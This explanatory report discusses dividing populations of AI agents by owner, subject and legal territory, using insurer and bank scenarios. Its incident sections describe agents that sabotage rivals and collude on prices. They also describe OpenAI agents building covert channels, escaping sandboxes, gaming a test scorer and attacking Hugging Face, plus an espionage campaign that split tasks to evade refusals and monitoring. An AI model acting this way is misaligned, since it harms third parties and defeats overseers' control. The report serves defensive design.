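With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately interfering and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But greater ability didn't reliably make agents more peaceful, since Mythos-class models often locked the others out before seeking an agreement.

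The obvious boundary is to let only one agent change the program at a time. It would have to be enforced from outside the server, because the agents had administrator rights there and could remove it. Anthropic didn't test such a restriction. It would block most of the methods the agents used, but it would leave open which language the program should use. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled that themselves by holding a speed contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent writing in Rust, a fast language, had looked for a test that seemed neutral but that it would probably win. These contests ended the conflict without anyone with authority choosing the language.

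### Coordination through a public price list

Closing the direct channels between agents may not stop them from coordinating. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told each to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, sellers in such a market undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

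The researchers then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This shared dependency still linked the agents, because each could post a price and read everyone else's. The agents may have needed very little information from the board, since copies of one model tend to make similar choices. Anthropic doesn't report a run without the board, so it is hard to separate the board's effect from the effect of using copies of one model.

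Unlike a private channel, a price list also serves customers, so the operator can't remove it without hiding prices from them. Reducing the information that prices can carry may not help much either. If prices run from £10.00 to £19.99, rounding to whole pounds cuts the information in each posted price from about 10 bits to about 3.3, but sellers can match rounded prices just as easily.

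## Incidents of 2026 in which separated agents made contact

In the incidents of 2026, agents found links that their operators had overlooked, whereas in most experiments on barriers, researchers decide which links the agents have. The largest incident began in OpenAI's research systems and ended with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets.

### A partition with one service in common

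OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes and, for many tasks, gave them no internet access. It intended them to work alone in most of its training and testing, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them Artifactory, a package service on its own network that downloaded packages from the internet for them.

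The package service was therefore a gateway, and OpenAI used it partly to reduce direct contact with the outside world. But it was also the kind of shared dependency that designers following the principle of least common mechanism try to avoid. Many sandboxes used the same credential, which let agents write to the service as well as read from it. If all 1,000 of the insurer's agents could likewise read from and write to its package repository, they would again form 499,500 connected pairs, however good the gateways between the 20 groups were.

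OpenAI's technical report traces the first contacts to tasks that agents couldn't finish. On 8 May 2026 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through the package service and failed, but accidentally left a file there. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database that was missing from its sandbox. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The shared credential already allowed them to do this without breaking into anything.

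By 26 May agents had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. The board had therefore not only linked the agents but also helped them get through the outer boundary.

### Why the first repair failed

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this early on. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages through the package service, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down.

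The investigation found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable. It brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. The people leading the response didn't yet understand the message board's significance, so the rebuild erased it only as a side effect.

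OpenAI had closed the old route, but by 8 July agents had made a new one. They could still create folders on the service without a credential, and other agents could see those folders, so they wrote their messages in the folder names. This was a covert channel, like the file locks in Lampson's example, but it could carry whole sentences.

The rebuild also didn't change what the model had learned. Most of the agents on the new board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during that training, and that the training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents.

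Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents invented a message board twice on 8 July. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had been exchanging messages in another part of the service for about five hours. Agents also shared some files through outside websites. Closing one of these routes would have left the others open.

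### From one request for help to 700 attackers

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. The agent that started the main board had concluded that the weakness it was assigned could never reveal the string, and posted a request for ideas.

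Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

This spread doesn't quite fit the models of contagion, in which correcting an affected agent sooner keeps that agent from affecting others. On the message board, each message stayed up after its author had finished, and new agents came to it. Correcting or shutting down the author would therefore have done little to slow the spread unless the operator also cleared the messages.

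One agent also became a hub, although OpenAI had planned no links between these agents. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. While the newer agent was active, it sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that could be traced back to it.

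Much of this work aimed to find a general way to make the test's automated scorer pass tasks that the agents couldn't solve. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. They also developed rules for working together, including ways to ask others to hold off or to veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July. An official channel might have had similar controls, but here they helped the agents organise work that OpenAI didn't want.

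On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day the agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, though some may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

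Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Many agents had already stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. An outside process probably ended them, but the investigators couldn't establish why. The damage is therefore a poor guide to how far the attack could have gone.

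On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found keys that agents from an earlier test had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. If the insurer restarts a compromised group with fresh agents but keeps its file store, the new agents could likewise continue from where the old ones stopped.

### The role of unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

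Some of these tasks were probably impossible, though this was unintended. ExploitGym estimates that agents can't exploit 30–40% of the targets through the specified weakness. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for other routes, and the package service was one of the few things it could reach. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents probably spent more time on the hardest tasks, so it is difficult to separate the effect of an impossible task from that of having more time to explore.

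Most agents seem to have joined the attack because they hoped it would help with their tests. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in how the scorer worked and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. An AI classifier produced these counts, and Wijk and colleagues had little time to check them.

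Many of the agents already had the right answer, which they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

The insurer's agents will also get tasks they can't finish, such as a claim that lacks a required document. If an agent can close the file only by producing a decision, it has a reason to look for the document in places it shouldn't. Letting agents return a claim as impossible would remove much of that incentive and would probably cost less than another barrier. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

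### Agents that declined to join

Some agents saw the board and refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and posted the idea on the board. A third vetoed it, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent.

But such objections rarely limited what agents did. One agent paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. This was a failed boundary by Jing and colleagues' definition, because the message carried more authority than its sender had.

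No agent is known to have warned a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. The insurer could give every agent a simple way to reach a human, but it shouldn't rely on agents to raise the alarm, because in this case even those that recognised the wrongdoing didn't report it.

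### How far the case generalises

OpenAI ran these tests without many of its product safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's set-up and instructions. Even then, a population of tens of thousands might contain a few agents that misbehave. If they share a message board with the rest, every agent that reads it can use a working method that one of them posts.

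OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, also weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue.

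The model behind most of the activity was also unusual because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. Agents without that training might have ignored the first note.

The 90% participation rate describes agents that were probably more inclined to misbehave than average. Tens of thousands of agents were running, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

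The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly all of a random sample of messages to agents whose transcripts they had. Their account of why the agents acted is less certain, because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They caught it making errors and often favoring the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out deception.

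These limits mostly concern why so many agents used the link. The link existed because separate sandboxes could write to the same service, so it would have been there even if every agent had behaved well. The insurer can therefore learn more from the case about its package repository than about how often its own agents would misuse it.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI has removed the package service from the environment where the agents ran and is rebuilding its defences on the assumption that any single sandbox, service or machine may fail. It describes four changes relevant to partitioning.

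High-risk code must now run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This makes it harder for an agent to reach the physical machine or other agents on it. But the barrier can fail, and on 9 July two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

One of those agents then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls stopped it, but it got out through the package service. The new design has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster of machines. These layers protect much better if they fail independently. A service that agents can reach from inside both layers, and that has its own internet connection, would remove most of this benefit because agents could use it to bypass both.

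The change to supporting services is therefore probably the most important. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that these sandboxes can still reach. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the live internet, directly or through another system. If a task needs web pages, a service can supply stored copies.

The new web-access service will need careful testing because it is another shared dependency. In May, agents used an earlier web-access service to create a repository on Hugging Face. Even stored pages could carry messages if one agent's requests changed what another agent saw. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its boundaries regularly. The insurer could run a simple test by giving one agent a random word to leave wherever it can, then asking an agent in another group to find it. Finding the word would reveal a link between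 the groups, but not finding it would show only that those two agents hadn't found a link.

The fourth change is a set of tools, still in development in August 2026, for halting every workload of a given type, or every workload that uses a particular agent or task. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, reported the related models shut down by the 23rd, and found one more version still running on the 29th. Agents built on the same model tend to share its faults, so the insurer might need to stop all agents of one kind across its 20 groups, even if only one group has shown a problem.

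Somebody still has to decide to use these tools. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had been in place on 27 June, it might have stopped the test two weeks before the attack, but only if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

The redesign has slowed OpenAI's work. OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security and safety, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It hasn't given a figure for the research lost or yet published evidence of how well the new barriers work.

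### Contact through public code repositories

OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents access so that the tests would resemble what a capable human attacker could do. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and in ten of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

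One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and agents in other runs found and used them. The agent had deliberately published its login details for others to find, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

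AISI's sandboxes separated the agents from the rest of its systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out. But the sandboxes didn't separate the agents from one another, because any public page that one agent can edit and another can read lets them communicate. The insurer's internal gateways have the same gap if its agents can post to public websites.

In some runs, agents took unsanctioned actions because a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but in others they did so even though they had everything they needed. Unsanctioned actions were much more common with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs) than with GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35). Most of these actions didn't involve contact between agents, so the figures don't show how often such contact happens.

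AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI did, although it had far fewer agents to stop. The alert came on 28 July, about three days after the misconduct began, and it came from general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the test. AISI is now adding dedicated test monitoring and finer network controls, and it will require a reason for each decision to grant internet access.

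### An open database behind a forum

Moltbook, the social platform for agents, was meant for contact between agents, but each agent was supposed to post only under its own account. In February 2026 the security firm Wiz reported that a configuration mistake had left the site's database open to anyone on the internet. The database held login tokens for about 1.5 million agent accounts, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. Outsiders could also change existing posts. Moltbook's operators fixed the problem after Wiz told them.

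Even an agent carefully isolated on a home computer would still have been reading posts that a stranger could rewrite. Waiting for several accounts to confirm a claim wouldn't have helped, because one intruder could have written as all of them. Wiz showed that this was possible, but not that anyone had done it on a large scale. The insurer would face the same risk if it kept the credentials of all 1,000 agents in one database, because anyone who gained access to it could act as any agent in any group.

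### When splitting a task hides its purpose

Separation helped the attackers in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, whereas in the other incidents agents or outsiders got around a separation that the operator wanted. A hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had Claude break the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Each agent saw only its own part of the plan, and one that saw all of it might have refused. Anderson explains that splitting the work this way got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

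The same could happen at the insurer. Suppose a dishonest manager asks the customer group for a list of people who haven't checked their accounts in a year. The manager then asks the records group to update the bank details of 50 of them, and the claims group to settle 50 small repair bills. Each request looks routine. An agent that saw all three would have good reason to suspect fraud, but the partition prevents any agent from seeing them all.

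Splitting up dangerous abilities, as Hyland and colleagues recommend, limits what an attacker can do by taking over one agent. But if the attacker directs all the groups' work, the split also keeps each agent from seeing enough to object. The insurer therefore needs to know whether it is mainly guarding against outsiders who can reach one agent or insiders who can give orders to many.

Watching each agent separately doesn't solve the problem. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked one agent's record at a time failed to catch harmful tasks divided among several agents. A monitor that reads the records of all 20 groups could connect the list, the bank details and the repair bills. But it would also bring together the private information that the partition keeps apart, and a hostile letter in any group could mislead it. The insurer could reduce that risk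 by giving the monitor no tools and allowing it only to send a person an alarm with the numbers of the records to examine.

Even that monitor would cover only the insurer's own agents. If an attacker gave each part of a task to a different company's agents, no company would have enough records to recognise the whole task.

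## Dividing agents by owner, subject and legal territory

When an attacker splits a task among several companies' agents, no company can solve the problem by regrouping its own agents. Boundaries between companies depend on contracts, technical standards and law. Some boundaries inside a company do too, because regulators may require it to keep certain work or data separate.

### Agents with one owner, a shared agreement or neither

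Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, sort deployments into three tiers. The tier depends on the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents:

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | One organisation | Members by agreement, or a platform | Nobody |
| Basis for trust | The owner knows where each agent came from | The agreement vouches for members | Verification, if any |
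| Failures that appear | Misread handovers, leaks between users | Bad-faith bargaining, collusion, overuse of shared resources | Fake identities, poisoned public tools, runaway copies |
| Who can act | The organisation | Each member, and whoever runs the shared system | Each organisation for its own agents; the rest takes collective action |

Failures accumulate from left to right, so an agent in an open environment can still misread a handover.

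A single owner can fix many failures by changing how its agents pass on work. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, an assistant asks a booking agent in plain text for a flight to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made it ask. The owner can also give each user a separate memory, which is probably safer than telling agents to be discreet. In one study, models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information in about 40% of tasks, even when explicitly told not to.

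Forms help less between companies, because each may read a field labelled "deadline" differently. Companies may also have opposed interests. In simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource such as a fishery, although a sustainable strategy was available. A company that restrains only its own agents would lose out to those that don't, so the limit has to come from the agreement or the platform. The same goes for records. Each company's logs stop at its own boundary, and investigators can join them only if the members share an identity system and sign their own records. (A signature doesn't prove that an action happened, but it stops a member from changing its account later.)

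In an open environment, a company can limit its agent to a narrow task, such as answering questions only from a product catalogue, or run a more general agent that relies on voluntary standards and public registries to decide whom to deal with. In both cases, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. Some controls have nobody to operate them. For example, stopping a failure spreading through several public registries would take a coordinated halt, but no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting the service.

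A company can also change tiers without noticing. The insurer's 20 groups all have the same owner, but once a garage sends its invoices through its own agent, the claims group is dealing with an agent that the insurer doesn't govern. An agent can also leave its tier. The security firm Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection and use it to answer an attacker's bot on Telegram. A fixed list of permitted services would block that route.

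The tiers are most useful for working out who can fix a failure. Reid and colleagues leave the choice of controls to each organisation and don't measure how much each control reduces risk. They also allow an "organisation" to be a division or even a team, which seems right because two departments with conflicting targets may need a written agreement between their agents even though the same company owns both.

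### Markets with adjustable boundaries

Agents with different owners often have to trade, so they can't be completely isolated from one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. The sandbox's permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. Cheating between agents harms nobody outside an impermeable sandbox, but it is fraud in a permeable one.

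Tomašev and colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind, expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. No single participant can prevent this, because if one bank kept its agents out, other banks' agents would still connect the market to ordinary finance. A fully sealed market would be useless, since agents need to buy real goods and serve real people. Tomašev and colleagues think permeability will probably vary by sector, and that agents in high-risk sectors may have to pass tests in an impermeable sandbox before release.

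Giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money can make the boundary less permeable. Suppose a company's agents may convert at most €100,000 a day into credits. If they get into a runaway bidding war, the company can lose the credits it already holds and another €100,000 that day, but the agents can't empty its bank account. A legitimate purchase of €150,000 would have to wait or get a person's approval. Tomašev and colleagues have in mind events such as the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices.

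*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by nearly the same team, is concerned with agents' abilities as well as money. It argues that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. It recommends dividing the market into smaller ones. For instance, an agent that runs code could not call an agent that reads data directly, but would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. People would check outputs before they affected real systems, although the paper warns that a capable population could overwhelm or manipulate the checkers.

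They also suggest that agents put down a bond before they accept high-stakes work. For an owner who cares only about profit, a bond of B deters cheating if

p × B > G

where p is the probability of losing the bond and G is the gain from cheating. If monitors catch one cheat in five and cheating brings in €10,000, the bond has to exceed €50,000. This may discipline the owner without having any effect on the agent, which might cheat even though its owner would rather it didn't. Large bonds would also exclude small firms.

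Safety checks can also put careful owners at a disadvantage, since their agents cost more and respond more slowly. The paper suggests that safety certificates could let these agents charge higher prices. It calls for prototypes of several market designs, starting with narrow uses, so adjustable permeability is still mostly a way to describe the choices.

### Whose agent is asking?

A gateway between owners can apply different rules to each owner only if it knows whose agent is making a request. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation that traced Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. On a platform like that, one person can use dozens of agents to make recommendations that appear independent, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

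The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project on identity for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) lists existing standards that the project might use. OAuth issues tokens that grant access to particular services, and OpenID Connect adds information about who has logged in. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM creates and cancels accounts across several systems. Most of this technology is already used for people and ordinary software.

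The harder problems appear among the paper's questions to the public. An agent's identity could last for years or only for one task, and it could belong to a machine, a program or an organisation. Least privilege is hard to define when nobody can fully predict which actions a task will need. An agent might also combine records that a user may see individually into an answer that the user should not see.

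*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal public responses. In November 2026 NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments, though NIST had released a summary of those it had received. The first phase would cover agents inside enterprises and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help most where one owner already controls the agents and least in an open environment.

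An agent with a reliable identity can still act on outdated permissions, a problem Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent, still relying on the old limit, closes a deal above $10,000. The seller has already accepted, so the buyer can't simply cancel.

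Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk. If 1,000 agents renew theirs every hour, the identity service handles 24,000 renewals a day, and an agent can keep acting for up to an hour after someone withdraws its permission. Renewing every ten minutes shortens that period but raises the load to 144,000 renewals a day. It also makes all the agents more dependent on the identity service, since a ten-minute outage could stop every one of them.

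*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. It proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person. *Distributional AGI Safety* would also make registration a condition of entry to the markets it describes. Neither scheme would cover agents whose owners don't register. According to Reid and colleagues, the cryptographic standards are ready, but agents have no widely trusted issuer of credentials comparable to Let's Encrypt, the free service that certifies websites.

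### Separating agents by their work

Dividing agents by subject means grouping them by the kind of work they do, regardless of who owns them. The most detailed guidance for finance is *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, published by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry. It recommends that each type of agent have its own execution environment, database, encryption keys and accounts with outside services. Critical agents may need separate virtual machines. It also recommends tagging every request with the agent's identity, which helps when agents of one type share an account.

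FINOS then has the institution draw up a matrix of permitted communications. For a bank with three types of agent, it might look like this:

| Sender | To payments | To lending | To fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | – | nothing | case details |
| Lending | nothing | – | application details |
| Fraud | "release", "hold" or "refer" | "clear" or "refer" | – |

Someone has to fill in t × (t − 1) cells of the matrix for t types of agent, which is six for the three types here and 132 for 12 types. They also have to check whole routes through the matrix, because free text from the fraud agents could carry a customer's payment history to the lending agents.

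Financial firms already separate duties among staff, so that the person who proposes a loan doesn't also approve it. FINOS wants the same separation among agents. As with replicas, this helps less if the proposing and approving agents share a model.

A hospital could divide its agents in a similar way. A billing agent usually needs the treatment code but not the doctor's notes. But a pharmacy agent that can't see a patient's allergies is dangerous, so the right division depends on what each job needs in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones. Dividing agents by subject also doesn't separate rival clients in the same field, and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to do that.

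FINOS acknowledges that isolation can slow agents down, complicate maintenance and hinder collaboration. Monitoring may become so expensive that an institution needs more agents to do it. The guidance gives no figures for these drawbacks or for how many failures the separation prevents.

### What the law requires when personal data crosses a border

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data can move freely within the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Chapter V restricts transfers to other countries. A company may send data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For other countries, it generally needs a safeguard such as contract clauses that the Commission has approved, or binding rules that regulators have approved for a whole corporate group. The exceptions, which include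 explicit consent, are narrow. The restrictions also apply if the recipient sends the data on to another country outside the area.

In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that exporters who rely on the standard clauses must also check whether the destination country's law undermines them. If it does, the exporters must add protection or stop the transfer.

Giving people in another country remote access to data can count as transferring it, even if it is never copied to a server there. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed.

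Ownership also affects what counts as a transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidance that a transfer takes place when one organisation makes data available to a separate one outside the area. A foreign subsidiary counts as a separate organisation, but an employee who opens the company's own files on a business trip does not. The company must still keep those files secure.

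Some countries go further and require local storage. Russia requires companies to keep its citizens' personal data in databases in Russia. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store data on domestic payments only in India. These companies may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the data there within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner.

Singapore has no general rule of this kind. Its Personal Data Protection Act permits transfers abroad if the recipient has to protect the data to a comparable standard. Its Banking Act forbids banks in Singapore from disclosing customer information except in circumstances the Act lists.

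### What these rules probably mean for agents

These laws regulate organisations and data, and don't cover how to divide a population of agents, so applying them to memory stores and gateways takes some inference.

The program that runs an agent's loop, its model, its memory and its tools can be in four different countries. If an agent in Frankfurt sends a customer's letter to a model that another company runs in Singapore, this probably counts as a data transfer, even if the agent stores the answer in Frankfurt. A company that wants to keep European data in Europe therefore has to check where each component is.

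Shared memory raises the same issue. If a Singapore subsidiary's agents can search a memory store in Frankfurt, the parent company is probably making everything they can read available to the subsidiary, even what they never read. An agent's notes about a customer are still personal data. Under the Indian rule, an agent abroad could process a domestic Indian payment but probably couldn't keep the details in its long-term memory. Sharing a model may also be a problem, because the European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

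Reid and colleagues recommend that, at the gateway, agents work with placeholders instead of real names and account numbers. Separate software would hold the real values and insert only those the recipient is allowed to receive. They also advise companies to jointly map the data that will pass between them, so that each can check its own legal duties. Following these design recommendations doesn't guarantee compliance, but prevention is worth the effort because a company can't recall data once another organisation's agent has received it.

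A boundary designed for data protection can be a poor barrier against errors. A forged rule about repair costs contains no personal data, so Chapter V doesn't stop it from spreading from Frankfurt to Singapore, but a harmless message may need legal review because it includes a name.

### A bank in Frankfurt and Singapore

Suppose a German bank owns a subsidiary in Singapore. The two companies run three groups of agents and also deal with the purchasing agents of a shipping company:

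| Agents | Owner | Subject | Where they run | Whose data they use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments group | German parent | Payments | Frankfurt | EU customers |
| Fraud group | Singapore subsidiary | Fraud | Singapore | Customers of both companies |
| Lending group | Singapore subsidiary | Lending | Frankfurt | Singapore customers |
| Purchasing agents | Shipping company | Buying | Unknown | Its own |

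No single criterion divides these agents correctly. If the bank grouped them by territory alone, payments and lending agents would share a group because both run in Frankfurt. If it grouped them by owner, lending agents could read the fraud group's suspicions about loan applicants. If it grouped them by subject, all the fraud data would be in one group, and European data would end up in Singapore.

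Suppose a payments agent notices that a German customer is sending €40,000 to an account at the Singapore subsidiary, and the agent needs to ask the fraud group to check the transfer. The matrix permits the request. Ownership is manageable because the parent controls both companies and can impose a common form and identity system. Territory is harder because the fraud group belongs to a separate company outside the European Economic Area, and Singapore had no adequacy decision as of 2025. The bank therefore needs approved contract clauses or group rules, and an assessment of Singapore's law, before the agent sends its first message.

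The gateway should pass a message only if the rules for owner, subject and territory all allow it. In this case it could send a case number, the amount, the time and a description of what looked unusual, while the customer's name stays in Frankfurt. The GDPR probably still applies to the message, because the bank can link the case number to the customer, but a compromised fraud agent would have much less to leak.

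The law also limits what the reply can reveal. The fraud group may know that the owner of the Singapore account is under suspicion, which is customer information under the Banking Act. Answering only "release", "hold" or "refer" reveals less than an explanation would, but "hold" still suggests something about the account, so the bank's lawyers would have to find an exception that covers it. They should do this when the gateway is being designed, because an agent can't sensibly settle the question for each payment.

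The lending group shows how much a computer's location can matter. All its customers live in Singapore, but the subsidiary runs the agents in the parent's data centre in Frankfurt. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, the parent is processing data in the EU on the subsidiary's behalf, so sending the results back to Singapore also counts as a transfer. Moving the agents to Singapore would remove that transfer, but it would also put them in the same territory as the fraud group, which has the same owner. Only the division by subject would then separate the two groups.

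When one of the shipping company's agents asks to change the account that receives the company's refunds, a valid credential may show the payments group that the agent comes from the shipping company. The bank also needs to know that the agent is currently allowed to change account details, so it should check with the shipping company at the moment of the change, through a contact it already has. If the bank and the shipping company have agreed on how to do this, they are in a small federation. Otherwise, the bank should treat the request like any other message from a stranger.

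### The cost of fragmentation

If the bank later had agents for every combination of two owners, three subjects and two territories, it would have 12 groups and 66 pairs of groups. Dividing by subject alone would give three groups and three pairs. The bank can avoid many of these groups and pairs by creating only the combinations it needs, and by placing work so that the boundaries between owners, subjects and territories coincide where possible. For example, each company could run its own fraud agents in its own territory.

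That arrangement would make some frauds harder to detect. Suppose the agents can recognise a criminal ring only after seeing six linked payments. If four pass through German accounts and three through Singapore accounts, a joint fraud group would catch the ring, but two separate groups would miss it. The bank could reduce this problem by having the groups exchange descriptions of suspicious patterns without customer data. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection in this way.

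Some divisions between agents protect nobody. If the German parent buys its agents from one supplier and the subsidiary from another, the two sets may use incompatible identity systems. Reid and colleagues note that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting such systems. The bank would have a boundary it never chose, and staff might get around it by sharing a password. A common identity standard could remove such accidental boundaries and so strengthen the bank's deliberate ones.

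### Better rules or harder walls

Barriers control what can pass between groups, but they do not give agents a reason to cooperate or a way to resolve disputes. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that AI research should pay more attention to the institutions that govern how agents interact, because the same population can behave very differently under different rules. It starts with the case of OpenAI's message board.

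Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with scientific publishing by AI agents. Those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it, so an operator whose agent submits papers would have to earn credits through adequate reviews. Agents with authority, such as editors, should have to justify their decisions and face independent appeals. Institutions should separate functions that need different standards, such as judging whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves.

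To catch errors, reviewers should be as independent as replicas in a vote and come from different operators. Published claims should remain open to correction and link to later work that depends on them. People should set the goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose how to pursue those goals. The institution should revise its rules as it learns.

At the bank, correction may be the most useful of these. If the fraud group withdraws a pattern because honest exporters also match it, every group that used the pattern should hear about it and reopen the affected cases. Isolating the groups can't make this happen, and isolating them too strictly would block the correction.

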